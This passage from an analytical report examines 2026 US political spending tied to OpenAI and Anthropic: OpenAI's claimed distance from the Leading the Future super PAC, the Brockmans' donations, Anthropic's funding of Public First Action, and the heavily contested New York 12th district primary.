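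### OpenAI's account of its distance

OpenAI's fullest statement on the subject is *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, published on 1 June 2026. The company wrote that it had given nothing to any super PAC, candidate or campaign, and that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity. It also said that it did not direct Leading the Future or "have visibility into their operations", and that no outside political group spoke for it.

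Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* challenged this account. Lehane had advised on setting up the network. People in AI policy believed he had also picked Josh Vlasto, one of its two leaders, and neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied it when asked. In May, Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, said in a text message that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He later wrote that the "corporate funders all have a say".

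Leading the Future replied that neither it nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI, and that its two leaders made all the decisions. OpenAI said that Lehane had been consulted at the start but was not currently involved. Leamer may have been using OpenAI's name as shorthand for Brockman. Even so, his messages suggest that someone senior in the network saw little difference between OpenAI and Brockman.

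The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy organization, accused OpenAI of "outright lies", but the public evidence does not establish that OpenAI lied. The company left Lehane's role out of its June post, a serious omission from a statement about its distance from the group, but the evidence does not show that it paid for or directed anything.

On the three questions, OpenAI does poorly at first and somewhat better later. It knew the committee's aims from the beginning because Lehane had helped with the planning. It could have disagreed publicly at any time but waited about nine months to publish its statement. The statement did not name any aim or campaign that OpenAI rejected, though Lehane told reporters he disliked some of the tactics.

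For most of those nine months, OpenAI had little reason to disagree with the committee. In 2025 OpenAI was also asking for relief from state laws, so the committee's campaign for preemption adds little evidence of OpenAI's views beyond its own letters. The two diverged in May 2026, when OpenAI endorsed SB 315. Build American AI later endorsed the same bill, after it had passed, and Leading the Future endorsed the RAISE Act. Transformer noted that these changes closely followed OpenAI's. They could also have been a response to voters, who were turning against the industry. Andreessen Horowitz does not seem to have changed its position, since another group it backs opposed both bills.

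OpenAI's employees objected more forcefully than the company did. Seven of them gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports stricter safety rules, according to *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026). The Brockmans had promised Leading the Future $50 million, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026). At the end of September, Brockman told staff that he did not plan to give the second half and called the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) attributed the decision to pressure from staff.

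That episode weakens the defence that Brockman's donations were purely personal. If employees could get him to cancel $25 million, OpenAI's other leaders could probably have influenced him too.

### Anthropic's counterweight

Anthropic paid for its side of the argument with company money. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards. The two shared four priorities:

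- transparency rules for frontier companies
- a federal framework, with no preemption of state laws "unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards"
- export controls on AI chips
- targeted rules on biological weapons and cyberattacks

Anthropic donated a second $20 million in July. Its announcement said that both donations were for public education and policy work, and that Public First Action could not use them to influence the election of any candidate (Anthropic, 2026). The February announcement had not mentioned this restriction. At the time, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) described Public First Action as a group backing congressional candidates.

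Public First Action has links to three super PACs, one for each party and one bipartisan. The restriction on Anthropic's donations keeps that money out of the super PACs' advertisements, but it has less effect than it appears to, because using Anthropic's money for educational work leaves the nonprofit more of its other donors' money for elections. Other donors had given most of the group's money by the end of June, when it had raised more than $80 million and Anthropic had given only its first $20 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

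*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that Dario Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First network. This was the same kind of donation as Brockman's, but one twenty-fifth the size.

Anthropic knew what it was funding and chose the conditions, so its donations are much better evidence of the company's position than Brockman's are of OpenAI's. They also make the October draft look worse, because the company was funding a group that opposed preemption without stronger federal safeguards while Anthropic's staff were offering Congress a bill that critics thought traded away state laws for too little.

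### The race in New York's 12th district

The two networks spent more against each other in Alex Bores's race for Congress than in any other contest. Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, ran for a Manhattan seat in the Democratic primary of 23 June 2026.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known link to a frontier company | $25 million from OpenAI's president and his wife | $40 million from Anthropic, to the network's nonprofit |
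| Position on Bores | Against | For |
| Spending on the race | More than $8.1 million | About $15 million |

Outside groups spent more than $40 million in total on the race, making it the most expensive House primary of the cycle, according to Sataua. Sledge's analysis of FEC records gives a slightly lower total for the two networks, $21.3 million, which was 42% of their primary spending.

Leading the Future opposed Bores, who supported AI regulation. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

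The committee said that it supports AI regulation but thinks Congress should take the lead (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*). This repeats the federal defence, which fits the race badly because Bores was trying to leave the state legislature for Congress, where he could have worked on the national rules the committee said it wanted. The committee might have feared that he would vote against preemption or write strict federal rules. The second reason would be an objection to the regulation itself. By the time of the primary, the committee had even endorsed the state law that made him a target.

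The spending against Bores may also have been meant to deter other legislators from regulating AI. Bores warned that it would, and Fairshake's method depends on this kind of deterrence. There is little sign that other legislators were deterred. Both networks became more cautious after the primary, and only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October, according to Sledge.

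### How much the spending reveals

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 cycle, by Citation Needed's count. Donations on this scale cost more than a speech and leave little doubt about the donors' general aims. A donor who gives $25 million to a committee that campaigns against state AI laws very probably opposes those laws.

A political committee's spending is weak evidence of a company's position on a bill. Brockman is only one person, though unusually influential, and OpenAI endorsed the RAISE Act as a model for other states while his committee, Leading the Future, was attacking the act's sponsor. Candidates also hold many positions. Leading the Future spent $200,000 supporting Representative Nathaniel Moran, who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. In Florida, it backed the Democratic incumbent, Jared Moskowitz, while Public First's Republican arm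 spent more than three times as much on his challenger, who lost. A legislator could learn almost nothing from either choice about whether OpenAI or Anthropic would accept a particular audit.

A letter on the bill costs less than a donation and gives legislators more information. Donations are most useful for checking such letters, especially when a company or its president gives money to people working against what the company has just endorsed. The withdrawal of a donation is harder to interpret. Brockman called his donation a distraction, and in October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. These remarks concern the campaign's drawbacks and results, and someone could make either one and still want Congress to override every state AI law.
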